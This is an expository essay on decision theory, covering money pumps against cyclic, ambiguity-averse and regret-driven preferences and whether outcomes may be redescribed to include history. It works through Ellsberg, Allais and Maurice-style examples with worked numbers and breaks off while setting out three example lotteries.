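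In the constraint version, the agent cannot depart from its plan. Gustafsson replies that adopting a plan doesn't remove the ability to break it. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options. A defender can accept this, because McClennen's agent is able to break its plan but doesn't.

In the second-order version, the agent's ordinary preferences stay the same, but a higher-order preference for being steadfast decides what it does. Gustafsson objects that the axioms apply to the agent's preferences overall, so a wish to be steadfast should already be among them. One reply is that steadfastness could be a requirement on how the agent pursues what it wants, like Thoma's rule about covered options, rather than something it wants. But this reply makes the second-order version depend on the same disputed claim about series of choices.

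The most modest version is the conservative one, in which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help in the $3,000 example, where the agent would prefer to switch, but it can help an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, which is A with a small fee. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, paying for something it already had. If it had planned to stop at B, the conservative rule would keep it there.

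Gustafsson doubts that abandoning the plan could be irrational when the agent doesn't prefer to keep it. In an online reply to a critic, he made the related claim that an agent choosing between B and A− shouldn't care that it could once have had A. Rabinowicz offers a milder defence, stressing that agents can reasonably expect to keep their plans in such cases, whether or not breaking them would be irrational. Such an agent may avoid the loss without being required to, but this doesn't show that every rational agent with incomplete preferences would avoid it.

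### Immunity without consistency

Even if Gustafsson is right about all six versions, it does not follow that only consistent agents can avoid money pumps. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) studied behaviour without first asking what would justify it. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions.

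An agent is invulnerable if no series of offers can lead it to a sure loss. This is a condition on where a series of trades ends, so an agent can meet it by letting earlier trades affect later ones. Suppose the professor with the three contracts refuses any swap that would bring back an earlier contract with less money. The dean's third offer is such a swap, so the scheme stops there, although the professor's preferences are still cyclic.

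This rule stops the pump, but it leaves the professor with an associate professorship and $40 less, though they would have preferred to keep the full professorship. Avoiding a return to the same contract with less money is much easier than avoiding every outcome one likes less than one's starting point.

An agent could also avoid every money pump by refusing all trades, but it would then miss every chance to gain. Cubitt and Sugden therefore consider a second requirement, called maximal opportunism, and prove that an agent can meet it and avoid money pumps while still violating all the standard consistency conditions. They have to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive a consistent ordering of options and the sure-thing principle. A defender of expected utility who accepts their framework must justify those two conditions separately, because the threat of exploitation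 alone does not establish them.

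## Unknown odds and the need to remember what was at stake

People who make Allais's choices may care about closed branches because they would regret refusing a sure prize. Ellsberg's urn raises the same problem for an agent that never feels regret and is merely cautious about unknown odds. Baccelli and Mongin find that redescribing outcomes works better for Ellsberg's choices than for Allais's, but only if one also redescribes the states of the world.

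### Judging a bet by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a standard model of this caution, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The agent has a set C of admissible probability distributions, which are the ones it cannot rule out. It works out an option's expected utility under each of them and judges the option by the lowest figure:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

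where f(s) is what option f pays in state s. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

In Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, the probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − b. If utility is simply dollars, the four $100 bets have these values:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case | Value |
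|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | b | 0, if there are no black balls | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3, if there are no yellow balls | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | $67 |

The agent prefers red to black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is Ellsberg's pattern. The fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be, so a payment on yellow insures a bet on black and makes it attractive.

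### News that the ball is not yellow

Now suppose yellow pays $100 in any case. After the draw, someone tells the agent whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black amounts to holding "black or yellow", which is worth $67, while planning to bet on red is worth $33, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious response is to update every admissible distribution by Bayes' rule. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3, if there were no yellow balls, to 1, if there were no black ones. The probability of black ranges from 2/3 down to 0. The worst-case probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

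If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and would have done so. Once it knows that the ball isn't yellow, it has the same information and the same two bets in both versions. To carry out its plan in both, it has to remember what yellow would have paid. Machina's point about past risks also applies here, where the odds are unknown.

An agent that foresees the switch knows that waiting will leave it with "red or yellow", worth $33. It will therefore pay up to about $33 to fix its bet on black beforehand, although it could bet on black for free after the news. It would pay the same amount to avoid hearing the news, because it would then still want to bet on black.

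Updating by keeping only the distributions that made the news most likely does not avoid this problem. Here, the only distribution left has no yellow balls and gives black a 2/3 chance. The agent then keeps its plan when yellow pays $100, but abandons red for black when yellow pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that every existing rule they examined breaks at least one of the two plans. A rule that considers only what is left must give the same answer in both versions, so it cannot keep both plans.

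### Two out of three

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, conclude that Ellsberg's choices are mistaken. They argue that anyone who accepts those choices as rational must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd. They explain the choices as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, people are sensibly wary of bets when someone may have manipulated the odds, and they carry this wariness over to experiments.

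Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can have only two of three things: the full range of attitudes to ambiguity, decision-tree separability (which this literature calls consequentialism), and dynamic consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein keep the last two, so they have to give up Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi sees this choice as their own preference about theories, which others need not share.

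He gives up dynamic consistency, and his agent is sophisticated, meaning that it picks the best plan it will actually follow. He denies that such an agent dislikes information. If it refuses the news in the urn example, it gives up information but also ensures that it will bet on black. An agent that could commit itself to any plan would never be worse off for hearing news, because it could always plan to ignore it.

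A second example from Siniscalchi separates the two effects. Without the news, the agent must choose between "red or yellow" and a bet on black. With the news, it gets $100 if the ball is yellow and otherwise chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. If it could commit itself, it would ask for the news and plan to bet on black when the ball isn't yellow. This plan gives it "black or yellow" and raises its worst case from $33 to $67. If it can't commit, it will bet on red after the news and end up with "red or yellow", which was available without the news. The inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the news here, though Siniscalchi has a richer example in which some of the value survives.

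Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes to guard against a later craving. But they say that a way of modelling uncertainty is not a craving, and that an agent who dislikes its model's implications can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should consider only preferences that the agent has thought over and decided to keep. If those preferences still conflict over time, pointing out the conflict again is not a criticism of how the agent handles it.

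This is a fair defence against the charge of confusion, but the agent still loses money. If it pays $30 to commit to black before the news, it ends up $30 poorer, whichever colour comes up, than if it had waited and then bet on black. Siniscalchi agrees that a rational agent avoids strictly dominated choices, but he doesn't count this as one, because the agent knows it would not carry out the cheaper plan. By Gustafsson's standard, the agent is still being exploited.

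### Letting beliefs depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency, but give up separability. Their agent still uses Bayes' rule, but applies it only to some of the admissible distributions. Its plan and the options it had determine which ones.

When yellow pays $100, the agent planned to bet on black. The version of their rule that discards the fewest distributions keeps every distribution under which black is at least as likely as red. Under these distributions, the probability of black after the news lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and that of red between 1/3 and 1/2, so black has the better worst case and the agent sticks to its plan. When yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black, and it bets on red.

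If the agent always regarded red and black as equally likely after the news, it would be indifferent between them and would have no reason to break the plan in either version. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a third option, which is to take $55 for certain once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. Before the news, this option is worse than the original plan in both versions: it is worth $55 against $67 if yellow pays $100, and about $18 against $33 if yellow pays nothing. To turn down the $55 later, the agent must give black at least a 55% chance in the first version and red at least a 55% chance in the second, so no single set of beliefs works for both.

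Their rules guarantee only that the chosen plan remains at least as good as the other available plans that pay the same on yellow. They prove that no rule of this kind can also preserve the agent's ranking of the plans it rejected, or keep a strict preference for the chosen plan from weakening to indifference. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity, including some based on regret.

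Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this agent's later bets depend on sunk costs. In a version of their example, yellow pays $100 if the agent invests $30 beforehand and nothing otherwise. Investing and then betting on black is worth $67 − $30 = $37, which beats the $33 from keeping the money and betting on red. So the agent invests, and when it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black. If the investment had cost $40, the agent would not have invested and would have bet on red. Siniscalchi finds this objection weak because the price only determines which plan was best. Even if the investment were free, an agent that made it would bet differently from one that didn't. Separability leads to a worse choice here too, because an agent that expected to switch to red after investing would value the investment plan at only about $3 and turn it down.

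Siniscalchi raises a different objection, using an urn that contains 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow pays, betting on black is one of two equally good plans. An agent that adopts it keeps only the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. The only such distribution has 30 balls of each colour, so after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent regards the odds as exactly even. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and keeps every distribution, so after the same news the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The odds are therefore known in one case and unknown in the other, even though the agent has the same information in both and Ellsberg had described ambiguity as a matter of what information a person has.

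The objection doesn't apply to Machina's agent, which knows the probabilities and only has to remember what it risked. It is also less damaging if the admissible distributions are just a convenient way of summarising preferences, as Siniscalchi describes such models. Someone who takes the distributions to be the agent's real opinion about the urn will find it much harder to accept that a lost payment can change them.

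Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a middle position. He agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. But he argues that a rational agent facing unknown odds looks for a robust choice, and that which choice is robust rightly depends on the context.

### Restricting the admissible probabilities

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) keeps separability and dynamic consistency but restricts which sets of admissible distributions an agent can have. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, and the set must be "rectangular". In the urn example, this means that combining any admissible probability of yellow with any admissible probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow must produce a distribution that is also in the set.

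The original set fails this test. The probability of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red given "not yellow" from 1/3 to 1, but the two are linked. If there are no yellow balls, for instance, the probability of red is exactly 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original also allows red to be certain when there are no yellow balls. In that set the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, so the agent no longer uses the one proportion it knew. The worst case for "black or yellow" is now $0, while the worst case for "red or yellow" is still $33. The agent plans to bet on red and does so, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices.

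Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent is going to learn. If it will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular, because red has a fixed probability of 1/3 and the remaining balls can be divided in any way. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but they say that a theory without it must also explain how the agent's conflicting selves reach a decision. The approach is also restrictive when consumption is spread over time. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that calculating value step by step in this way, under a standard monotonicity condition, implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, the agent's caution about unknown odds cannot change when all its prospects improve by the same amount of utility.

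In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that critics have applied dynamic consistency to the wrong decision tree. A plan covers the situations that the agent expects, and an agent betting on the urn may expect either to learn whether the ball is yellow or to learn nothing. The plan to bet on black then covers two later choices. The agent may prefer red in one and black in the other, so the conflict that the critics describe doesn't follow. Hill also argues that such an agent refuses free information only when accepting it would mean losing other information that the agent expected to receive.

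This answers critics whose examples give the agent information it didn't expect. It doesn't defend Ellsberg's choices when the agent knows in advance that it will learn only whether the ball is yellow. For that case, Hill proves that a consistent agent's beliefs must have essentially Epstein and Schneider's rectangular form.

### Regret against a fixed menu

Savage's 1951 rule of minimising the largest possible regret raises a similar question about memory. Regret here means the gap between what an option yields in some state and the most that any option on the menu would have yielded in that state. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) ask whether the menu should still include options that the agent has already given up.

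Their example is a student with an exam in two days, who doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. These utilities satisfy the conditions they set:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The student plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. If she then compares only the two plans still open to her, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. If she still counts the lost option of studying on both days, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 8 for playing, as before, so she studies.

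Halpern and Leung prove that an agent of this kind never reverses its plan if it measures regret against one fixed menu and learns nothing new about the world. When it learns something, a fixed menu is still necessary in general, because two problems can have the same remaining choices but different best plans at the outset. But a fixed menu isn't sufficient, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Suppose the only bets are on red and black, yellow pays the same under both, and the agent judges each bet by its largest expected regret. Before the news, the expected regret is $33 for black and up to $67 for red, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it then updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, the largest expected regret becomes $100 for black and $67 for red, so the agent switches to red even though its menu hasn't changed.

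Halpern and Leung also consider a rule that weights the expected regret under each distribution by how likely the news was under that distribution. If there are no black balls, the chance of hearing "not yellow" was only 1/3, so the $100 regret from betting on black counts as $33. The largest weighted regret from betting on red is still $67, because the news was certain if there were no yellow balls. The agent therefore keeps its bet on black. For consistency in general, they need a further condition on the admissible distributions, similar to rectangularity.

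The agent in this example doesn't have to remember what yellow would have paid, because that payment cancels out when it compares the two bets. For the same reason, it bets on black even when yellow pays nothing, whereas most people in Ellsberg's example would bet on red.

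## Whether exploitation survives when outcomes include their history

Machina's agent avoids losing money by letting branches it can no longer reach guide its later choices. An agent can also include the past in its outcomes, as Broome did with regret, and then choose only by what lies ahead. Gustafsson traces this reply to money pumps to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who made it in 1986. Someone who pays for a thing they could have kept for free may not see it as the same thing they would have had by keeping it.

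Suppose the dean gives the professor with cyclic preferences a new set of offers. The professor can pay $20 immediately to keep the full professorship and get no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate contract and, if the professor refuses that too, a free swap to the assistant contract. Reasoning backwards, the professor would accept the last swap, and would therefore accept the one before it. The initial choice is between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so the professor pays.

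But a professor might prefer the associate post to a full professorship that cost $20 when it could have been free. That professor refuses to pay and takes the associate contract. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, made much the same point while arguing that rational preferences need not be transitive.

Schick's reply works for people who mind being exploited, but someone who makes Allais's choices out of regret minds refusing a guarantee and then losing. Including that history in the outcomes affects the money pump differently.

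### The Allais pump with regret in the outcomes

Gustafsson doesn't apply his pump to an agent of this kind, so the calculation below is new, with utilities chosen for easy arithmetic. Winning nothing has utility 0, a million has utility 1 and five million has utility 1.2. Winning nothing after refusing a sure million has utility −2. The agent learns its prize but not the winning ticket, so if it chooses 2B and loses, it never finds out whether 2A would have won.

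- 1A: 1.
- 1B: 0.89 · 1 + 0.10 · 1.2 + 0.01 · (−2) = 0.99.
- 2A: 0.11 · 1 = 0.11.
- 2B: 0.10 · 1.2 = 0.12.

The agent chooses 1A and 2B, and it maximises expected utility in doing so.

As before, the agent starts with 2A if a coin lands heads and 1B if it lands tails. It can pay a fee of 0.002 units of utility at once to avoid a later offer of 2B or 1A for a fee of 0.004. Suppose that a sure million minus the fee still counts as a sure million.

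| Plan | Value after heads | Value after tails | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start | 0.11 − 0.002 | 1.01 − 0.002 | 0.558 |
| Refuse at the start, swap later | 0.12 − 0.004 | 1 − 0.004 | 0.556 |
| Refuse every offer | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Without the exploiter, the gamble would be worth 0.56. Option 1B would then be worth 1.01, because an agent that loses has not refused anything.

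The agent behaves as Gustafsson predicts. It would pay for the swap after either result of the toss, so refusing at the start leads to 0.556, and it pays the first fee to get 0.558. But this doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Under Gustafsson's principle, paying is irrational only if the agent gets what it would have had by refusing every offer, made certainly worse in some respect it cares about and otherwise the same. That would require refusing every offer to be worth the original 0.56. It is worth 0.55, because the agent would have turned down a sure million that the exploiter's offer made available.

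The whole difference comes from one case in 200, in which the coin lands tails and ticket 1 wins. Both agents then end up with nothing, but the one that refused every offer has turned down a million, while the one that paid at the start had no million to turn down. In the other 199 cases the agent that paid is 0.002 worse off. It has therefore bought insurance against regret at a price that is good by its own standards.

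### Paying to prevent an offer

The exploiter still leaves with real money. How much it can collect at the start depends on the later fee. With a later fee of 0.004, the agent will pay at most 0.004 up front, since it could otherwise wait and swap. If the later fee is 0.01 or more, the swaps no longer improve on refusing, and the agent will pay up to 0.01 to prevent the offers. (If the exploiter could take the money and make the offers anyway, paying would buy nothing.)

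In a simpler but stranger case, the coin has landed tails, the agent holds 1B, worth 1.01, and someone is about to offer it a free swap to 1A. If the offer arrives, the agent will accept it and have a sure million, worth 1. It would therefore pay up to 0.01 to prevent a free offer that it would accept. The threat to make the offer can be credible, because 1B pays $1.39 million on average, and anyone who cares only about average winnings would gladly give a million for it.

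For the same reason, a friend choosing for the agent without asking should pick 1B. An agent with Allais's preferences over money alone would want 1A regardless of how it was obtained, and would welcome the free swap. An observer could therefore distinguish the two agents by asking how much each would pay to avoid the offer.

Paying to prevent an offer is a choice between situations, which the framework of Koch and colleagues allows, and it reveals how much the agent minds a refusal. Their example is a decision maker who can afford to carry out a policy in only one city and has to choose between different populations. Gelman and Mikhaeil suspected that a money pump must exist against utilities that count what would have happened. Someone can certainly collect money from an agent that pays to prevent an offer, but in return the agent avoids the offer, as it wanted.

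An agent that pays to satisfy a history-dependent preference may be buying what it wants rather than being exploited. A man who hates drumming may pay his neighbour not to practise, and nobody concludes that it is irrational to hate drumming. Gustafsson himself says that money has no special connection with rationality, and that an agent who doesn't prefer having more of it does nothing irrational by freely losing it. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes an agent that moves from A to B to C and back to A because it likes a world with that history. It points out that orthodox decision theory counts this agent as rational even if it pays for every round.

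The comparison with drumming is imperfect, because drumming is loud whatever the man decides to do about it, while the offer hurts the agent only by giving it a choice. If an agent cares only about its winnings and maximises expected utility, an extra option that it can decline without loss never makes it worse off. Our agent can't decline without loss, because it minds declining.

By Gustafsson's definition, then, the agent is paying for something it prefers, so it isn't acting against its own standards. But it is no safer in practice, because people who know about its regret can profit by threatening to make it generous offers.

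### Whether a lost opportunity is a sunk cost

Gustafsson discusses outcomes that record history under the name of the Fine-Grained Approach, one of the six versions of resolute choice. He concedes that such outcomes can make a money pump impossible. An outcome that includes "having refused the dean's first offer" can occur only in a tree where the dean made that offer, and an agent who cares about this history may not have the preferences that the pump requires. He objects that a rational agent would not care about it.

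Gustafsson takes the simple pump first. The professor has already swapped twice, now holds the associate contract, and can have the full professorship back for a fee. A professor who hates being exploited might refuse because the full professorship used to be free. But that opportunity is gone whatever the professor does next, so it is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a failing project, and Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about it for its own sake. He admits that this substantially restricts what people may want, which purely formal decision theory does not do.

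Gustafsson argues that when the dean asks for $20 at the very start, the professor should treat the full professorship as already lost, even though nothing may seem sunk yet. If the professor refused, no further offer could exploit them, so they would follow their ordinary preferences and swap the full professorship away. The professor can foresee this, and so knows from the start that they will not keep it for free.

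There seems to be a tension here, since Gustafsson judges the professor irrational by comparing what they end up with to an option they no longer have. He says that paying for something one could keep for free is irrational, but that paying for something one can no longer have for free need not be. On his view, the fault lies in the set of preferences that led the professor to the last offer, where paying may be the best option left for someone with those preferences.

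His argument fits the professor better than it fits the agent with regret. The professor could treat the free professorship as lost only because they predicted that they would give it up. When the agent with regret chooses between 1A and 1B, it can still take the million, so it is deciding whether to risk losing the million, not trying to rescue something it has lost. To condemn this agent, Gustafsson needs the broader claim that a missed opportunity can never make an outcome worse in itself, even for someone who has yet to miss it. That claim is close to ethical actualism, the principle that only what actually happens matters, which Bradley and Stefánsson reject.

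Philosophers also disagree about whether people should ignore sunk costs. Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that they need not always do so. Someone who hates wasting a theatre ticket, for instance, can buy one in advance to make sure of going out on a cold night. Gustafsson sides with a 1996 rebuttal. Even if honouring sunk costs is a useful habit, that doesn't show that the price of the ticket is a reason to go once the night has come.

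### Regret that someone feels

Gustafsson objects to caring about a lost opportunity for its own sake. A woman who expects to lie awake regretting that she refused a million has another reason to care, because she wants to avoid that distress. The distress would be real and would come after the gamble, so it is not a sunk cost when she chooses.

Even if it is irrational to regret something she can no longer change, she has good reason to plan around the regret as long as she can't get rid of it by deciding to. Similarly, people with an unreasonable fear of flying have good reason to take the train. If regret explains her choices, the pump gives her no reason to change them.

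It is less certain that regret does explain them, because the feeling has to be both strong and selective. With the utilities above, the agent prefers 1A to 1B only if the penalty is greater than 1, so the regret must hurt more than having nothing instead of a million. A milder regret is enough if the extra four million matters less to the agent. If five million were worth 1.11 instead of 1.2, any penalty above 0.1 would produce both of Allais's choices.

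The feeling must also come from refusing an offer, not from preventing one. Suppose the agent pays at the start, sees the coin land tails, and wins nothing. It knows that the exploiter would otherwise have offered it a sure million. If that feels as bad as having refused the million, paying at the start is worth only 0.548, so the agent does better to wait and swap, which is still worth 0.556. It then pays the exploiter 0.004 instead of 0.002, though it still prefers this to refusing every offer.

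### An agent that feels no regret

If we remove the penalty and leave the other utilities as they are, 1B is worth 1.01 and the agent prefers it to 1A. The agent still prefers 2B to 2A, but it no longer makes Allais's pair of choices. In the pump, it refuses to pay at the start. After heads it pays 0.004 to swap 2A for 2B, which is worth 0.01 more, and after tails it keeps 1B. This plan is worth 0.563 at the start, compared with 0.56 for the original gamble, so the agent pays only for an improvement.

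An agent without regret can still make Allais's choices for another reason, such as valuing certainty. If its outcomes are only sums of money, Gustafsson's original argument applies to it in full, because no difference in the outcomes makes up for the fee.

Such an agent could still care about the fact that it refused a guarantee, since caring about a fact of this kind doesn't require a feeling. A person can want Ann and Bob to have an equal chance of the kidney even if neither patient will ever know how the hospital decided. But this agent won't suffer from having refused the guarantee, so it cares about the lost opportunity for its own sake, which Gustafsson calls irrational. A Humean, who thinks that reason doesn't choose our ends, will reply that this is a taste like any other. The money pump can't settle this disagreement, because whether the agent has lost anything depends on who is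 right.

Adding history to the outcomes is a less natural defence for people who are cautious about unknown odds. Elga and Gustafsson consider an agent who would rather bet that a coin lands heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would rather bet on tails than that no such life exists. Suppose an informant knows how the coin landed and whether there is extraterrestrial life, but will reveal only whether the two match. They match if the coin landed heads and there is life, or if it landed tails and there is none.

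If they match, the bets on heads and on life win or lose together, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If they don't match, the bet on heads wins exactly when there is no life, and the bet on life wins exactly when the coin lands tails. Suppose the agent would then like the bet on life at least as much. Whatever the informant says, it will no longer prefer the bet on heads, as it does now. Like the agent with Ellsberg's urn, it will therefore pay to avoid the news, though it could have listened for free and kept its bet. (If it would prefer the bet on heads after learning that the answers don't match, the same problem arises with the bets on tails and on no life.)

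This agent could escape by Schick's route only if it minded keeping its bet after hearing the news, and a dislike of unknown odds doesn't explain why it should. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge in a footnote that there are many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability, and that a full argument would have to answer them. It would also have to show that suitable preferences without this sensitivity to unknown odds are safe from such pumps.

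## Which differences between outcomes may count

Whether the money pump harms an agent who feels regret depends on whether having refused a million may count as part of the outcome. If any fact may count, every pattern of choice is consistent with expected utility theory, so the theory rules nothing out. Excluding some facts requires a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the axioms can't provide because they only relate preferences to each other.

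### A cycle that disappears

Broome illustrated the problem in *Weighing Goods* with a man called Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells the story. Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, so his preferences seem circular.

Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering. So he counts two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, and ranks everything as follows:

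home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, and in each of his three choices Maurice takes whichever option stands higher in it.

Redescribing outcomes works even when the agent has no recognisable motive, such as fear of looking cowardly. If we describe each option together with the menu it appeared on, and assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picked and 0 to whatever it turned down, then any set of choices maximises utility. Even the professor with the three contracts no longer has cyclic preferences, because a full professorship offered alongside an associate one is now a different outcome from a full professorship offered alongside an assistant one.

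After considering whether regret could explain Allais's choices, the psychologist Amos Tversky concluded in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints", in a passage quoted by Baccelli and Mongin. People could use it neither to predict what others will do nor to advise them. Gustafsson finds the same worry in the 1955 paper that introduced the professor.

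Broome used this worry to argue against moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational by itself, but that a set of preferences is irrational if they don't fit together. To say that Maurice's preferences conflict, a Humean has to say that Maurice must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, which means calling a single preference irrational. A Humean who won't say this has to accept that any pattern of choice can be consistent.

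Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't assess whether that description is legitimate. A separate theory of representation would have to do that. Humeans who accept this reply can keep their view of preferences, but they must concede that the axioms alone don't determine whether Maurice is consistent.

### Rules for telling outcomes apart

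Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when rationality permits a preference between them. Gustafsson proposes that they count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference. The rules differ if two outcomes are so unlike that a rational agent can neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. They would then count as a single outcome under Broome's rule, which Gustafsson finds implausible. But Gustafsson also argues that rational preferences are complete. If he is right, such cases never arise and the two rules always agree.

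If the woman with $0 lies awake regretting the million she refused, both rules treat her outcome as different from her neighbour's, because it is rational to prefer $0 without that distress to $0 with it. Both also distinguish a kidney that Ann gets through a fair toss from one she gets through favouritism, provided that it is rational to care about fairness, as most people would agree it is.

Suppose instead that the woman feels no regret and differs from her neighbour only in having once had a better offer. Gustafsson says that she should be indifferent between her $0 and her neighbour's, since the lost offer is a sunk cost. On that view, the two are the same outcome, and Allais's choices violate independence. Someone who thinks that she may care about the offer can apply either rule and conclude that the outcomes differ and that she doesn't violate independence. The rules don't settle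 the disputed case, because applying either one requires first deciding whether she may care about the offer.

There is also no obvious formal difference between the lost offer and the fair toss, since both concern something that could have happened and didn't. Gustafsson allows a concern with what could have happened when it is about fairness, but not when it is about a missed opportunity. That may be correct, but showing it requires an argument about fairness and opportunity.

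The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid such arguments by asking what the agent actually prefers. Does Maurice prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering? Nobody can face this choice, because one can turn down Rome only when it is on offer. But if Maurice has this preference, he cares about what he turned down. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, Dreier considers him irrational.

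Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home and Rome to mountaineering, but Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home whether or not she turned down Rome. Yet her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. She would pass if Dreier extended the test to every pair of redescribed outcomes, but few people have worked out so many preferences about choices they can never face.

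Baccelli and Mongin still prefer Dreier's approach to Broome's, because a reason that could justify someone's choice may not be the reason they had. But they doubt that anyone could apply this approach to Allais's choices. A person may say that she avoided 1B because she would have regretted losing. We can't infer from this whether she regards $0 under 1B and $0 under 2B as different outcomes, since regret can affect preferences in several ways.

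Schwarz raises a more basic objection to Broome's and Gustafsson's rules in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and will pay to get it. Under either rule, x and y are the same outcome, so paying for x violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks the person is doing exactly what she should given her desire, and that any irrationality lies in the desire rather than the choice.

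### What a full theory of regret does to Allais's choices

For Baccelli and Mongin, the main trouble with redescriptions is that they are only sketches, and no rule for distinguishing outcomes can fix that. They make three complaints:

- Redescriptions are often incomplete. The usual one adds regret on ticket 1, but on tickets 2–11 someone who chose 1A or 2A misses five million and could regret that too.
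- They save the axioms in a trivial way. The sure-thing principle survives only because it no longer applies to the two choices. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription under which the principle leads from a preference for 1A to a preference for 2B.
- They ignore the rest of decision theory, which has detailed theories of regret and disappointment.

Their remedy is to substitute one of these theories for the label "with regret" and see what follows. They begin with Savage's rule of minimising the largest possible regret. If the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 10 and 12, the largest regret is 2 under 1A and 10 under 1B, so the agent takes 1A. The figures are the same for 2A and 2B, so it takes 2A. Later regret theories also keep the sure-thing principle, so they can't produce Allais's pattern with Savage's tickets either.

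Disappointment instead comes from comparing what a lottery paid with what the same lottery could have paid. In a simple version, when a result's utility is below the lottery's average, the agent subtracts 0.8 times the difference from that utility.

| Option | Average utility | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1B | 10.1 | 0.19 | 9.95 |
| 2A | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
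| 2B | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.34 |

This agent makes Allais's choices. But the value of a prize on one ticket now depends on what the other tickets pay, and this breaks the sure-thing principle. (Baccelli and Mongin themselves judge each option by its worst result after subtracting disappointment. On their figures, that rule actually favours 2A, because losing is less disappointing under 2A than under 2B. Averaging over the tickets avoids this problem.)

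Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a developed theory can keep the sure-thing principle or reproduce the Allais paradox, but not both. This must be so if outcomes are sums of money determined by Savage's tickets, because Allais's choices then violate the principle. Someone who redescribes the outcomes can reply that they meant the principle to apply only to outcomes such as "$0 with disappointment", where it holds.

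The complaint about triviality still applies to this reply. How serious it is depends on what the defender wants. If the defender wants only to show that a rational person may make Allais's choices, it is enough that the choices are compatible with the axiom. But if the defender wants the axiom to explain the second choice, or to determine what else the person should choose, the axiom has to connect the two choices.

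The theorem that Koch and colleagues proved in 2026 answers two of the three complaints. Their outcomes record what every option would have paid, so they leave nothing out, and their regret function comes from the existing literature. But independence no longer connects Allais's two choices, and violations return when Koch and colleagues translate the agent's preferences back into preferences between ordinary lotteries.

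They give an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely payments:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

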